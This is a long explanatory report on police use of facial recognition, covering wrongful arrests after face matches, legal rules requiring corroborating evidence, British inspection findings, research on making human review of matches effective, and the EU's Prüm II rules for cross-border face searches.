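Students chose the lookalike from the largest gallery more than twice as often as those from the two smaller galleries, and about 2.4 times as often as the average filler in his line-up. They chose the lookalikes from the smaller galleries only about 1.3 times as often as the average filler, so those lookalikes were not much more at risk of being picked than anyone else in the line-up.

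These figures also show how much a witness's choice should add to a detective's suspicion:

odds of guilt after the choice = odds before × (share of culprits chosen ÷ share of innocent suspects chosen)

The multiplier is about 6.7 (54.9 ÷ 8.2) for a lookalike from the gallery of 500 and about 2.7 (54.9 ÷ 20.2) for one from the gallery of 24,000. The witness's choice is still evidence, but much weaker evidence than a detective may suppose.

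In the invented example where only 100 of 1,000 culprits were in the gallery, the searches produced 95 true leads and 45 false ones. If police put all 140 people in line-ups and arrested everyone a witness picked, they would arrest about 52 culprits and nine innocent people. About 15 per cent of those arrested would be innocent, compared with 7 per cent at the error rate for the smallest gallery.

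The experiment has several weaknesses. The result for the largest gallery rests on 21 choices in 104 line-ups. The researchers also had to replace two of the six culprits before testing that gallery, so a few unusually confusing faces could account for part of the jump. Little changed between 500 and 5,000 images, so it is hard to predict what would happen with 49 million, the number Michigan searched in the Robert Williams case. The participants were also students who had spent a few minutes sorting photographs of a man's face, which is different from seeing a stranger during a robbery.

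The paper's claim that larger galleries also make mistaken witnesses more confident has less support. Students who chose someone from a line-up containing the lookalike from the 24,000-image gallery rated their confidence at 6.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.4 for the 5,000-image gallery and 5.8 for the 500-image gallery. The difference between the largest and smallest galleries could easily be chance, and the averages include students who chose a filler. Students who chose someone from a line-up containing the culprit were more confident, averaging 7.5.

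In other ways the experiment may understate the problem. The researchers picked fillers for their likeness to the culprit, which gave the lookalike more competition than he would have in the kind of line-up the ACLU describes. They also left out the analyst who normally chooses from the candidate list. A good analyst would reject some lookalikes, but those who got through would tend to be the most convincing.

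### When the match is right and the arrest is wrong

Better reviewers would have prevented some of these arrests, but not that of a 38-year-old supermarket assistant manager whose case came to light in Florida in autumn 2026. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* reports that a sex offender had copied two photographs from the man's Facebook page and sent them to an undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched for the face in the photographs, correctly matched it to the man and arrested him. After he posted bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his children.

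The photographs did show him, so the match was correct, and ten examiners working independently could all have confirmed it. But comparing faces could not show who had been using the account. The police needed other evidence for that, such as records of the phone or internet connection used to access it.

So corroboration has to reveal when reviewers and witnesses have accepted a lookalike and, when the match is correct, connect the person to the crime. A useful test of any piece of evidence is whether it would probably have turned out differently if the suspect were an innocent lookalike. A second reviewer's agreement and a line-up built around the match do poorly on this test. Bank records, work rosters, phone locations and stolen goods do well, even when police looked for them because of the match.

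### Rules that require other evidence

Several US jurisdictions have made corroboration a legal requirement, but they differ on whether a line-up can provide it.

Washington State's law, in force since 2021, forbids police to use a facial recognition result as the sole basis for probable cause but allows them to combine it with other lawfully obtained evidence. A similar Maryland law, passed in 2024, requires the additional evidence to be "independently obtained". That wording is stricter, and a defence lawyer could argue that a line-up built around a match does not meet it, though the law doesn't settle the point. A lawyer at the ACLU of Maryland, quoted by Davis Vanguard, says the group asked both the legislature and the state police to specify what further investigation should follow a match, and blames their refusal for failures like the one in Kimberlee Williams's case. Her arrest came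 three years before the law, so it does not show how the law works.

Detroit went further in June 2024, when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit. The city paid him $300,000 and accepted rules that a court can enforce for four years. Police may not arrest someone based solely on a face match, or on a match followed by a line-up. They may hold that line-up only if independent and reliable evidence links the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks and to review cases since 2017 in which a face search contributed to an arrest warrant.

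Indiana applies the same idea statewide. Under a law that took effect in 2026, which Argueta and colleagues quote, police who identify a suspect by facial recognition may not hold a line-up until they have evidence besides the match that points to the suspect's guilt.

| Rule | Arrest on a match alone | Arrest on a match and a line-up | Line-up on a match alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington State | Forbidden | Not expressly forbidden | Not expressly forbidden |
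| Maryland | Forbidden | Unclear | Not expressly forbidden |
| Detroit settlement | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Indiana's line-up provision | Not covered | Not covered | Forbidden |

The right-hand columns matter most because a ban on relying solely on the match would have made little difference in many of the known cases. Detroit's 2019 policy prohibited arrests based solely on a match, but four years later its officers arrested Woodruff after a match and a line-up. Police in Jacksonville could also cite a line-up. Under Detroit's present rules, they could not have held one for Richardson without first finding something that tied him to the stolen car.

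Even the stricter rules can allow weak evidence. Indiana's provision does not specify how strong the other evidence must be, so an officer might offer a similar build or an old conviction for a similar offence. Many innocent people would share those features. Such details would less easily meet Detroit's requirement that the evidence be reliable and link the person to the crime.

The issue is different for live alerts because the officer and the suspect are in the same street. According to the UK government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*, the officer there decides what to do after an alert, and must have reasonable grounds to believe that this person committed an offence and that an arrest is justified. Watchlists often include people already wanted for a known offence, so the officer mainly needs to establish identity, which they can do by asking for a name and documents.

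### Detroit after the settlement

Detroit police ran 136 face searches in 2021 and 100 in 2023. The number fell to 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Only one of the 2025 searches produced a lead.

The settlement probably contributed to this fall of 91 per cent in two years. If detectives must find independent evidence before they can hold a line-up, searching a blurred still saves them less work, and some won't do it. But the settlement came halfway through 2024, and searches may already have been falling by then. Woodruff had sued the city the year before, and the publicity alone could have made detectives wary.

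A member of the city's police oversight board welcomed the low number and said that the technology should be a last resort. That is a reasonable reading, but the low number could also mean that the rules have discouraged searches that would have helped to solve serious crimes. We can't tell from the figures which reading is right, because they don't show how many crimes went unsolved for lack of a search or how many false leads the police avoided. One lead from nine searches is a poor result, but nine searches are too few to judge the technology by.

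All nine searches were for Black men. A rule that reduces the number of searches reduces the number of people exposed to a false match, but it does not change who those people are.

### What inspectors found in Britain

British police have national guidance that a match is intelligence and needs corroboration. In 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency to examine whether officers follow it. In its November announcement, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, HMICFRS reported that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a possible match through further enquiries.

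Some officers acted on that misunderstanding. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the inspectors' finding that officers had relied too heavily on the technology in a small number of cases, "which led to inappropriate investigative action". According to Biometric Update, less experienced investigators were also more likely to request searches, so the people who used the technology most readily often understood its limits least. Nearly two-thirds of the users who answered a Home Office survey could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year, though this figure is only a rough guide because just 13 per cent of eligible users replied.

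Forces are supposed to catch misuse by auditing 1 per cent of their search records. Of the 43 forces covered by the figures in LBC's report, two had audited the correct number and ten had audited more. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who couldn't get into the database, and 22 had sent in incomplete figures or none. On this evidence, about three-quarters of forces could not show that they were meeting a fairly modest requirement.

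The inspectors could not establish whether bias in the national database's algorithm had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Poor records make this hard to determine, so the absence of known cases is less reassuring. Gould (2026), in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, quotes the body for police and crime commissioners as saying that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design". Gould also describes the arrest of Choudhury after a face match. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says that police held Choudhury for nine hours, and mentions another case in which a roofer from London ended up in court.

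The inspectorate called retrospective searching a valuable and proportionate tool when officers use it properly, and said it had reduced the need to publish suspects' pictures in the media. Its 16 recommendations concern matters such as national standards, supervision and training. Biometric Update reports that the inspectorate wants every force to have a policy by mid-2027 and mandatory training to be in place by the end of that year.

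The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) reached compatible findings by auditing forces' compliance with data protection law. These audits show whether a force has sound procedures, not whether its officers identified the right people. The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* (August 2026) summarises five audits that led to 107 recommendations. Forces generally had a documented legal basis for what they did, and complied better in live use than in retrospective searches. The matters needing urgent attention included training, senior oversight, record-keeping and checks on accuracy and bias.

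Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that Greater Manchester Police received only a "limited" rating for retrospective searches, because it had no policy for using the national database and had not defined responsibilities. West Yorkshire's rating was "reasonable". The forces accepted 93 of the recommendations in full and the other 14 in part. ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) notes that Essex Police suspended live deployments before its audit because of possible problems with accuracy and bias.

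A senior officer in South Wales told Computer Weekly in 2025 that the technology had never led to a wrongful arrest there. This may be a sign that corroboration works, since the force's written procedure requires officers to look at other evidence before an arrest. But there may also have been a wrongful arrest that nobody has yet discovered.

### Immigration officers and "definitive" matches

US immigration officers appear to have followed nearly the opposite rule. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses Mobile Fortify, a phone app that photographs someone's face and searches government records for a name and immigration status. In October 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had described a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said an officer could disregard evidence of US citizenship, including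 a birth certificate, if the app identified the person as a foreigner.

Thompson was a critic of the agency and was relaying what officials had said, which is weaker evidence than a written policy. But if the account is accurate, the rule removes the main protection against a false match. Lipps got out of jail because a prosecutor gave her bank records more weight than the software's result. Under the rule Thompson described, an officer could give the software's result more weight than a birth certificate.

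The app can be wrong. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media reported a border official's testimony that the app had returned two different names for the same detained woman. An officer who treated the first result as definitive would have had no reason to scan her again.

A match can be good reason to doubt a document, since documents can be forged or borrowed, an officer on the street may have no quick way to test them, and a face is hard to fake in person. But it doesn't justify ignoring the document, because without further checks the officer can't distinguish a false match and a genuine birth certificate from a true match and a forged one.

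### "Only a lead"

Police usually respond to wrongful arrests by saying that a match is only a lead. Amanda Blakeman, who speaks for British police chiefs on the national database, told LBC that searches provide "investigative leads, not evidence" and that investigators must check further. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, which runs the system that Jacksonville's police use, says that its results are never "matches" and blames failures on "a people problem". Jacksonville's sheriff told a local television station that he would throw a detective out of his office for offering a face match as probable cause.

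This is accurate as a statement of policy and fair as a defence of the software, which in most of these cases returned similar faces, as it was designed to do. But the warnings already existed when police made the arrests. Michigan's analysts had put one in their report on Williams, and Clearview requires its customers to treat results as leads. An instruction not to rely on a match seems to have little effect unless it also specifies what an officer must find before making an arrest.

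The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office makes a stronger claim about Richardson, that it would be wrong to assume facial recognition was the deciding factor in his arrest. The published facts do not support this. The only other step anyone has identified is a line-up, and without the match the police had no known reason to include a man from Charlotte in it.

The arrest of Robert Dillon, also in Florida, suggests that a facial recognition match can even narrow an investigation. Police in Jacksonville Beach were looking for a man who had approached a child in a McDonald's in November 2023, and the same Pinellas system listed Dillon among its possible matches. He lived more than 300 miles away and says he had never been to the town. According to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, his complaint alleges that the investigating officer left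 evidence in his favour out of the warrant application and ignored a report that the suspect was a "regular" customer. If that is right, the officer set aside evidence that the suspect was local and pursued a man who lived across the state.

A detective who starts from a face match has more to prove than one who starts from an ordinary tip. A neighbour or former accomplice who names a suspect usually knows of some connection between that person and the place or the crime. A search of tens of millions of photographs can return someone with no connection to either. People in Tennessee, Oklahoma and North Carolina became suspects this way in places they had no link to.

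A corroboration rule still allows police to investigate the person the software found. They can ask where he was, check his phone records with a court's permission, or look for the clothes seen in the footage. Police can fairly object that some crimes leave only a picture, and that a strict rule will let some guilty people go. But the rule prevents a conviction only when the investigation finds nothing more, and police then can't tell a guilty man who left no other evidence from an innocent one who looks like him.

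## What makes a human review more than a formality?

A review is more than a formality if the reviewer would probably have rejected the match had it been false. This matters even where police must find other evidence, because the review determines whom they investigate. There is good evidence for choosing reviewers by testing them and for having several people judge the match separately. There is little support for short training courses, and some sensible precautions, such as having reviewers write down their reasons, have hardly been tested.

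### Judging the faces before seeing the score

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, a study in which Towson psychologists attached random scores to innocent faces, suggests that police software hide its scores, shuffle the candidates and leave out details such as criminal records. Alternatively, the software could reveal the scores after the reviewer has recorded an answer, and log any change of mind. A supervisor or defence lawyer could then find out if a reviewer had switched from "different" to "same" on seeing a score of 98.

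The evidence for hiding scores is mixed. In the Towson experiment, the scores changed how alike the faces seemed but not whom people accused. Of those who named a culprit, 34.5 per cent chose the face with the highest score and 33.6 per cent chose the face with the lowest. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, imitated the Italian police's search system, which always returns 50 candidates. They gave 180 people ten such lists each and found that showing similarity percentages made no significant difference overall.

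When the faces appeared one at a time and the list did not include the right person, participants wrongly chose someone 24 per cent of the time if they saw no percentages, 44 per cent if they saw them, and 52 per cent if they saw them but were told to ignore them. With only 20 people in each group, these differences could be chance, but they give no reason to expect that telling reviewers to disregard the score would deal with the problem.

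Screen layout had a clearer effect. When the right person was not on the list, people wrongly chose someone 28 per cent of the time if the screen showed a grid of faces, compared with about 40 per cent if it showed them singly or in fours. This goes against the Towson psychologists' advice, drawn from eyewitness research, to show candidates one at a time. Neither experiment settles the question for police, since the Italian participants first had to memorise the target face, although they could call it up again beside any candidate.

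Hiding the score permanently would also remove a useful warning, since a score near the threshold made people more cautious in the experiment by Mueller and colleagues. Asking reviewers for a first answer before showing them the score keeps that warning and adds almost no work.

### Shorter lists and more photographs

Heyer and colleagues found that long candidate lists lead to more false choices, but shorter lists may leave out the culprit. White and colleagues cite a NIST test in which an older Cognitec algorithm put the right person among its top eight in about 90 per cent of searches of 1.6 million mugshots. A limit of eight would therefore have missed about one in ten of the people who were in the database.

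Limiting the length of the candidate list should exclude the right person less often with the best current algorithms, which usually rank that person first if the photograph is good. It will exclude them more often with blurred stills, but reviewers are also least able to pick the right face from a long list with such images. The limit works best together with a similarity threshold, so that the list can be empty if no candidate is close enough.

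A shorter list also leaves time to look at more pictures of each person on it. Merino and colleagues point out that in the Detroit case, Robert Williams's current licence photograph was in the same gallery as the expired one the analyst chose, but it did not make the list. Neither photograph made the other algorithm's list. Algorithms do miss people, so these absences did not prove his innocence, but they were a good reason to compare the newer photograph as well.

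### Comparing features, with enough time

The usual guidelines for feature-by-feature comparison come from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), whose members include the FBI and London's Metropolitan Police. *Forensic Facial Comparison*, a 2021 review, reports studies that validated the method when people followed the FISWG guidelines, but it calls for further tests with women's faces, make-up and masks. Edakoth and colleagues add that the guidelines cover procedure, not the combined accuracy of the reviewer and algorithm. An agency could therefore follow every step without knowing how many false matches it accepts.

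Examiners who use the full method do well on hard images. *A forensic facial examiner and professional team advantage for masked face identification* (Noyes, Moreton and colleagues, 2025) used 20 image pairs so difficult that people in a pilot study were right only 51 per cent of the time. Examiners working alone were wrong on 16.4 per cent of the pairs, and untrained people on 39.1 per cent. The examiners had eight weeks and their usual tools, while the untrained group did the test in one sitting, so some of the advantage may come from time and equipment.

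A full comparison can take many hours, but Australian passport reviewers checked an average of 60 candidate lists a day, or about 480 faces at eight to a list. No police force could fully examine that many faces, but a reviewer can quickly discard those that clearly don't match and pass any face that might lead to an arrest to a reviewer who compares it more slowly. That second reviewer needs protection from deadlines. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, people who had only a few seconds to look were more easily misled by a machine's errors.

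### Choosing and training reviewers

Agencies mostly rely on training courses to make reviewers accurate, but the courses mostly don't work. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, examined the content of eleven courses, nine of them run by police, passport, border and security agencies. Only two mentioned error rates, and fewer than half told trainees that the task was difficult. Many taught trainees to sort faces by shape, such as round or square, although the researchers had already found that this didn't help.

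People were then tested before and after four of the courses. Two one-hour online courses made no difference to students' accuracy. A half-day course made no difference to the accuracy of 204 government staff, yet 93 per cent of them believed they had improved. A course like this could do harm if it makes reviewers more confident without making them more accurate.

A three-day course in feature comparison for a British police service had better results, but only on good photographs. On images like those in real cases, the 32 trainees scored 72 per cent afterwards, compared with 71 per cent for people who hadn't taken the course. These results show that a certificate from a short course is poor evidence of competence. They don't show that examiners' training is useless, because examiners train for far longer and work beside experienced colleagues.

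Selection looks more promising, because people differ so much to begin with. On a candidate-list test in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional natural ability to identify faces, scored 76 per cent, forensic examiners 69 per cent and students 46 per cent. Stricter entry standards seem to help too. In *Selecting police super-recognisers*, a strictly chosen group scored 73.4 per cent on a candidate-list test, and a more loosely chosen one 65.4 per cent.

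Agencies need to choose the entry test carefully. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* reports that scores on a well-known test of face memory did not predict accuracy on its comparison task, and warns against relying on a single test or self-selection to choose people. White and colleagues recommend testing staff on a simulation of the work they will do. Even the best groups got about a quarter of the lists wrong, so an agency that selects well still needs other safeguards.

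### A second reviewer who doesn't know the first answer

A second reviewer can catch the first one's mistakes only by making different ones. Suppose that each of two reviewers accepts 21 per cent of false matches and recognises 67 per cent of true ones, as the volunteers did with the closest lookalikes in the Edakoth experiment, and that police act only if both accept. If their errors are independent:

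- both accept a false match: 0.21 × 0.21 = 4.4%
- both accept a true match: 0.67 × 0.67 = 45%

If the two reviewers always make the same mistakes, 21 per cent of false matches still get through and the second reviewer adds nothing. These rates come from untrained people looking at clear photographs, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't predict how a police unit would perform.

Requiring both reviewers to agree discards many true leads. In the invented example with 285 true leads and 35 false ones, adding a second independent reviewer would cut the surviving true leads from about 191 to 128, and the false ones from seven to one or two. Losing another 63 true leads to avoid about six false ones may be justified before an arrest at gunpoint, but it is harder to justify before a phone call to check someone's alibi.

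A third independent reviewer who settles disagreements would recover many of the lost leads.

| Rule | False matches accepted | True matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 21% | 67% |
| Two must agree, independent errors | 4.4% | 45% |
| Two must agree, identical errors | 21% | 67% |
| Third reviewer settles disagreements, independent errors | 11% | 75% |

Adding a third reviewer gives more accurate results than a single reviewer on both false and true matches, but protects innocent people less than requiring the first two to agree. It also takes much more work, because at these rates the first two would disagree on a third of the false matches and 44 per cent of the true ones.

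Real reviewers will fall somewhere between independent and identical errors. Hiding the first answer removes one cause of shared mistakes, because a colleague's verdict can be as persuasive as a computer's, as Howard and colleagues found. The AI Act's two-person rule does not expressly require it. Even reviewers who know nothing of each other's answers will tend to fail on the same faces, because some lookalikes fool nearly everybody. If half of all false matches fooled 2 per cent of reviewers and the other half fooled 40 per cent, the average would still be 21 per cent. But two reviewers working separately would both accept 8 per cent of them, almost twice the figure for independent errors:

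(0.02² + 0.40²) ÷ 2 = 0.08

Howard and colleagues cite work by Dowsett and Burton in which pairs of people did better than individuals, but either did no better than their best member or did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. In the test with masked faces, professional teams gave wrong answers on 9.2 per cent of image pairs, compared with 16.4 per cent for single examiners. Each team followed its own agency's practice, so the result can't show whether it is better for team members to work separately or together.

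Reviewers can still talk to each other once both have recorded an answer. According to Towler and colleagues, weaker performers became more accurate on later tests after working with stronger ones.

### When to combine people with machines

Averaging a person's judgement with an algorithm's score can be more accurate than either alone. *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (University of New South Wales, 2018) reports that combining one examiner's responses with the leading algorithm's gave a perfect result on one test. In an October 2025 paper, Phillips and colleagues investigated when this works.

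Researchers took the ratings that 73 people, from students to forensic examiners, had given 84 pairs of faces on a five-point scale. They rescaled an algorithm's similarity scores to match and averaged them with each person's ratings. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pair showing one person is rated more alike than a randomly chosen pair showing two. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

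The algorithm alone scored 0.947. Averaging a person's judgment with the algorithm's helped most when the two were about equally accurate, and the benefit shrank as the gap grew. Someone who scored as low as 0.855, or 0.092 below the algorithm, could still improve the result. Beyond that gap, most people made it worse. About a quarter of all the person-algorithm pairs did worse than the algorithm alone.

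In a second test, with 184 people and a different algorithm, combining every person's judgments with the algorithm's lowered average accuracy from 0.958 to 0.944. Combining them only for people whose accuracy was close enough to the algorithm's, and using the algorithm's answer alone for the rest, raised it to 0.975. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same data they used to measure the gain, so the gain would probably be smaller on new data. The algorithms dated from 2017 or earlier, and fewer people would come close to the accuracy of a current one on good photographs.

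The same rule held for pairs of people, and well-chosen pairs did much better than random ones. An agency that knows its reviewers' scores should therefore not routinely pair its best with its worst. Merino and colleagues found no sign that police combine separate judgements in this way.

Using these averages as human confirmation raises two problems. First, when a reviewer is much less accurate than the algorithm, the rule is to accept the algorithm's answer, which laws on human confirmation forbid. The agency would have to find a better reviewer instead. Second, averaging can override a reviewer who is right. Every false match on a candidate list scored highly enough to be included, so the average could still favour "same" when the reviewer says "probably different". If police can act only when the reviewer accepts the match, the reviewer keeps a veto, and the average can serve as an additional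 check.

### The power to say no, and a reason for saying yes

There is little direct evidence on how a reviewer's authority to reject a match affects accuracy. The argument for giving reviewers that authority is that a procedure favours acceptance if they must justify every rejection to a detective who wants a name, while nobody questions an acceptance. An agency can reverse that bias by letting any reviewer end the process with a rejection and requiring a second opinion before anyone acts on an acceptance.

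Reviewers also need the option to say that the images are inconclusive, which software that offers only "match" and "no match" takes away. In the masked-face test, teams gave this answer for 11.2 per cent of pairs and single examiners for 8.8 per cent, but untrained people for only 3.4 per cent. Some of the professionals' advantage came from recognising when the images supported neither conclusion.

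Written reasons make a decision easier to challenge, but it is less clear that they make it more accurate. The Michigan analyst could list features that Williams shared with the man in the still, but a good lookalike would also share features with him. On a more useful form, the reviewer would first record whether the image is good enough to compare, then what differences they saw and how those could arise if both pictures showed the same person. In Fargo, an officer filling in such a form would have had to explain why the woman on the bank's cameras lacked Angela Lipps's neck tattoo. Examiners also seem to be best at looking for differences, since those at the Australian passport office stood out by choosing fewer strangers as matches.

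### Measuring a review with planted tests

The share of matches that reviewers reject is the easiest figure to collect, but it is weak evidence of how well they review. When nearly every alert is right, as in London, even a perfect reviewer will reject almost none. A high rate can be just as misleading. On the 320 invented leads, a reviewer with the volunteers' error rates would reject 38 per cent and let through about seven of the 35 false ones, while someone who rejected 38 per cent at random would let through about 22.

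To tell these reviewers apart, an agency has to know whether some of the matches they see are correct. It can do this by planting tests in the ordinary workload, as White and colleagues suggest. The false matches should be pairs that the agency's own software scores highly, at the image quality its reviewers usually face. The Towson psychologists propose adding lookalikes who died before the crime, so that anyone who chooses one is certainly wrong. The tests must also include true matches, or a reviewer could get full marks by rejecting everything. A supervisor must remove each test before anyone acts on the answer.

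Measuring how often reviewers miss false matches takes many tests. If a reviewer catches all of 60 planted false matches, the agency can be 95 per cent confident that the true miss rate is below about 5 per cent. To measure a miss rate of around 21 per cent to within five points, it would need about 255 planted matches. Most agencies would have to pool results across a unit or collect them over a long period. The tests may also understate the miss rate, since people catch more false matches when they see them more often.

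That last effect is also a reason to plant tests. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who check identity documents, recommends practice with feedback. Real cases seldom provide feedback, but reviewers can learn the same day whether they judged a planted test correctly.

To show how reviewers reached their answers, a log should record the probe image as the reviewer saw it, the gallery, the length of the list, the time spent, each reviewer's first answer, and any change after they saw the score or a colleague's view. The agency can then spot acceptances made in two seconds, or a reviewer who always ends up agreeing with the software's first choice. It can also check how often two reviewers disagree. If they had the volunteers' error rates and made errors independently, they would disagree on about 43 per cent of the 320 leads. Trained reviewers should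 disagree less often, but if two of them never disagree over hundreds of leads, either the matches were easy or one is copying the other. The agency can find out which by giving both of them the same planted false matches.

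## How does the EU stop a facial match from releasing a name automatically?

The Prüm II Regulation allows a computer to send a suspect's photograph to another country's police but requires a person to send the suspect's name. Police in the country that ran the search must first confirm the match. An official in the country that holds the photograph must then decide whether to release the details linked to it.

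The name comes from the German town of Prüm, where seven countries signed a treaty on police cooperation in 2005. Since 2008, EU rules based on that treaty have let police compare DNA profiles, fingerprints and vehicle registrations across borders. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on the automated search and exchange of data for police cooperation* (2024) adds facial images and police records, and applies in every EU country except Denmark. It also replaces direct links between countries with a central computer system, the router, which does not appear to be running yet.

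### One search, from Lisbon to Warsaw

In an invented case, a camera in a Lisbon jeweller's films a robber whom nobody in Portugal recognises. Polish police hold a custody photograph of him from an old burglary. A search would go through these steps:

1. Portuguese police record the reason for the search, including the case, the offence, and whether they want to identify someone or learn more about a known person.
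2. They send the still to the router, which passes it to the police databases of some or all of the other countries and to Europol, the EU's police agency.
3. Poland's computer searches its photographs and automatically returns the matching images, each with a reference number but no name.
4. If Portugal has asked for it, the router ranks the candidates from all the countries in a single list.
5. At least one qualified member of staff in Portugal compares the faces and decides whether to confirm a match.
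6. Portugal tells Poland about the confirmed match, describes the facts and gives the category of offence.
7. A person in Poland decides whether to send the man's details.

Portugal may search only in an individual case, and only if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least one year under Portuguese law. That is a low bar, since ordinary theft carries up to three years in France and five in Germany. Portugal does not send the recorded reason for the search. The request contains only a country code, the date and time, a request number, and the still with its reference number. Polish police therefore learn nothing about the robbery until step 6, after their photographs have reached Lisbon.

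The details that Poland may send are the core data. For an identified person, these are:

- names and aliases
- date of birth, place and country of birth, nationality and gender
- when and where police took the photograph, and for what offence
- the case number and the authority in charge of the case

The list does not include an address, so Portuguese police would need a separate request to find the man. If the matching image showed an unknown person from another crime scene, Poland would send only the last two items on the list, which could still link the two crimes.

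### When the 48 hours start

Once the software has found a match, a qualified person in Portugal has confirmed it, and Portugal has sent the facts and the offence, Poland must return the core data within 48 hours.

The regulation sets no deadline for the person comparing the faces, who could take a week over a difficult still. This is good because time pressure makes reviewers more likely to accept a machine's errors. The 48-hour limit starts at the confirmed match, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Summaries of the regulation often get this wrong and imply that the reviewer has a deadline. HuffPost's *Bruselas quiere que la policía comparta tu cara y tu ADN* starts the 48 hours when the system detects a match, and Biometric Update's *Next stop for EU's police biometric data-sharing rules* describes them as a time limit for officials to review matches.

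In some countries, police need a court's permission before they can release personal details. These countries may take longer than 48 hours, but only for as long as they need to get that permission. If the court refuses, the router notifies the police who asked. The court applies national law, and the regulation does not require it to look at the two faces.

If Poland missed the deadline, it would breach its duty to reply on time, but the name would stay in Poland until somebody there decided to send it.

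### What the official in Poland decides

Article 47(6) prevents automatic release by making the return of core data "subject to the decision of a human". It doesn't specify that person's rank or training. Recital 29 calls for human intervention in the decisions to search, to confirm a match, to request core data and to release them, so that "no core data will be exchanged in an automated manner".

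The Polish official must judge whether the request is proportionate under Polish law, given the facts and the seriousness of the offence. Whether the two faces belong to the same man is a separate question, which the official may be unable to answer because they may have the custody photograph but not the Lisbon still. Poland normally has to delete the still once its computer has replied, unless it needs the still for the comparison or the exchange of core data. When Portugal then asks for the man's details, it identifies the match by its code numbers.

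It is not entirely clear what happens if the official doubts the match. Under the regulation, core data "shall be returned" once the three conditions are met, but a human decides whether to release them. The European Commission's *Decyzja wykonawcza Komisji (UE) 2026/1064* (2026), an implementing decision with the technical rules for the router, lists three situations in which Portugal would be told that it will not receive core data: the request is disproportionate, a court has refused permission, or, for DNA, a fuller profile of the same person rules out the match. It lists no equivalent for a face that does not appear to match. The list may not be exhaustive, and recital 29 keeps member states in control of the release, so an official with serious doubts could probably refuse.

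The official could also catch an error that comparing faces would not reveal. For example, Polish records might show that the man was in prison in Kraków on the day of the robbery. Looking that up would take far less than 48 hours and would provide the kind of independent evidence missing when US police arrested people hundreds of miles from the crime. However, the regulation doesn't require this check, and an official can comply by considering only the seriousness of the offence.

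### What crosses the border before anyone looks

The ban on automatic exchange covers core data but not photographs. Articles 24 and 37 require the requested country's computer to search without delay and automatically send back the matching facial images and their reference numbers. At that point, nobody in either country has compared the faces.

The images may not come with any other data that directly identify the person. This rule works better for fingerprints than for faces, since few people can recognise a fingerprint. A detective might know the man in the photograph, or could find his name with a commercial face search. The regulation forbids such a search in most cases. Police may use the images only to check the match, obtain core data, prepare a request for legal assistance or keep logs, unless the country that supplied them agrees to another use. They must also delete images they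 don't need for these purposes. But the country that sent the photographs has to trust the recipients to comply.

A single search can send a large number of photographs abroad. The Commission's decision allows up to 30 candidates in each country's reply. In exceptional circumstances the police running the search may ask for 100, and they judge for themselves whether the circumstances are exceptional. Portugal can search 25 other countries and Europol, so the limits are:

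- normally: 26 × 30 = 780 candidates
- exceptionally: 26 × 100 = 2,600 candidates

Some candidates will be the same person photographed more than once, and police may request fewer candidates or search fewer countries. Still, reviewing 780 faces would take more than a day and a half at the pace of the Australian passport staff, who checked about 480 a day.

The decision sets no minimum similarity score for faces. It requires each list to contain as many candidates as the requesting police specify, as far as the other country's system allows. If countries apply this literally, every list will be full even when the robber is in none of the databases, and Portugal will receive hundreds of photographs of people with no connection to the robberies. A country whose system discards low-scoring candidates may return fewer photographs.

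EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objected to this part of the design. Biometric Update's *EDRi, Statewatch call for ban of EU wide police facial recognition system* quotes its argument that the exchange will always share the biometric data of people who don't match, so that someone can make the comparison. This is almost inevitable for faces, because in a list of 30 different people, at least 29 are not the culprit.

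Under the Commission's decision, the requesting country receives every country's full list of candidates, whether or not it asks the router to rank them all centrally. The router could have reduced the problem by ranking them and forwarding only the closest few.

Poor probe images will make the lists worse. Police can search with a custody-style photograph taken from the front only if it has at least 60 pixels between the eyes. For pictures taken in uncontrolled conditions, such as the still from the jeweller's, the decision requires only sufficient resolution and quality, and leaves the details to eu-LISA, the EU agency responsible for the router. These minimum standards do not apply to photographs already in national databases.

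### Fingerprints, DNA, police records and number plates

The regulation treats faces more cautiously than fingerprints or DNA in some respects. Only facial searches have the one-year threshold and an express ban on discriminatory profiling. The Commission must also review the image quality standards if a report shows a high risk of false matches, a duty that applies only to faces. But the human checks after a match are almost the same for all three.

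| Data searched | Offences | What must happen before personal details cross the border |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | Maximum sentence of at least one year | One qualified reviewer confirms, then a person in the other country decides |
| Fingerprints | Any | One qualified reviewer confirms, then a person in the other country decides |
| DNA | Any | One qualified reviewer confirms, then a person in the other country decides |
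| Police records | Maximum sentence of at least one year | The requesting country gives reasons, then the other country decides |
| Vehicle registrations | Any | No separate confirmation or release decision |

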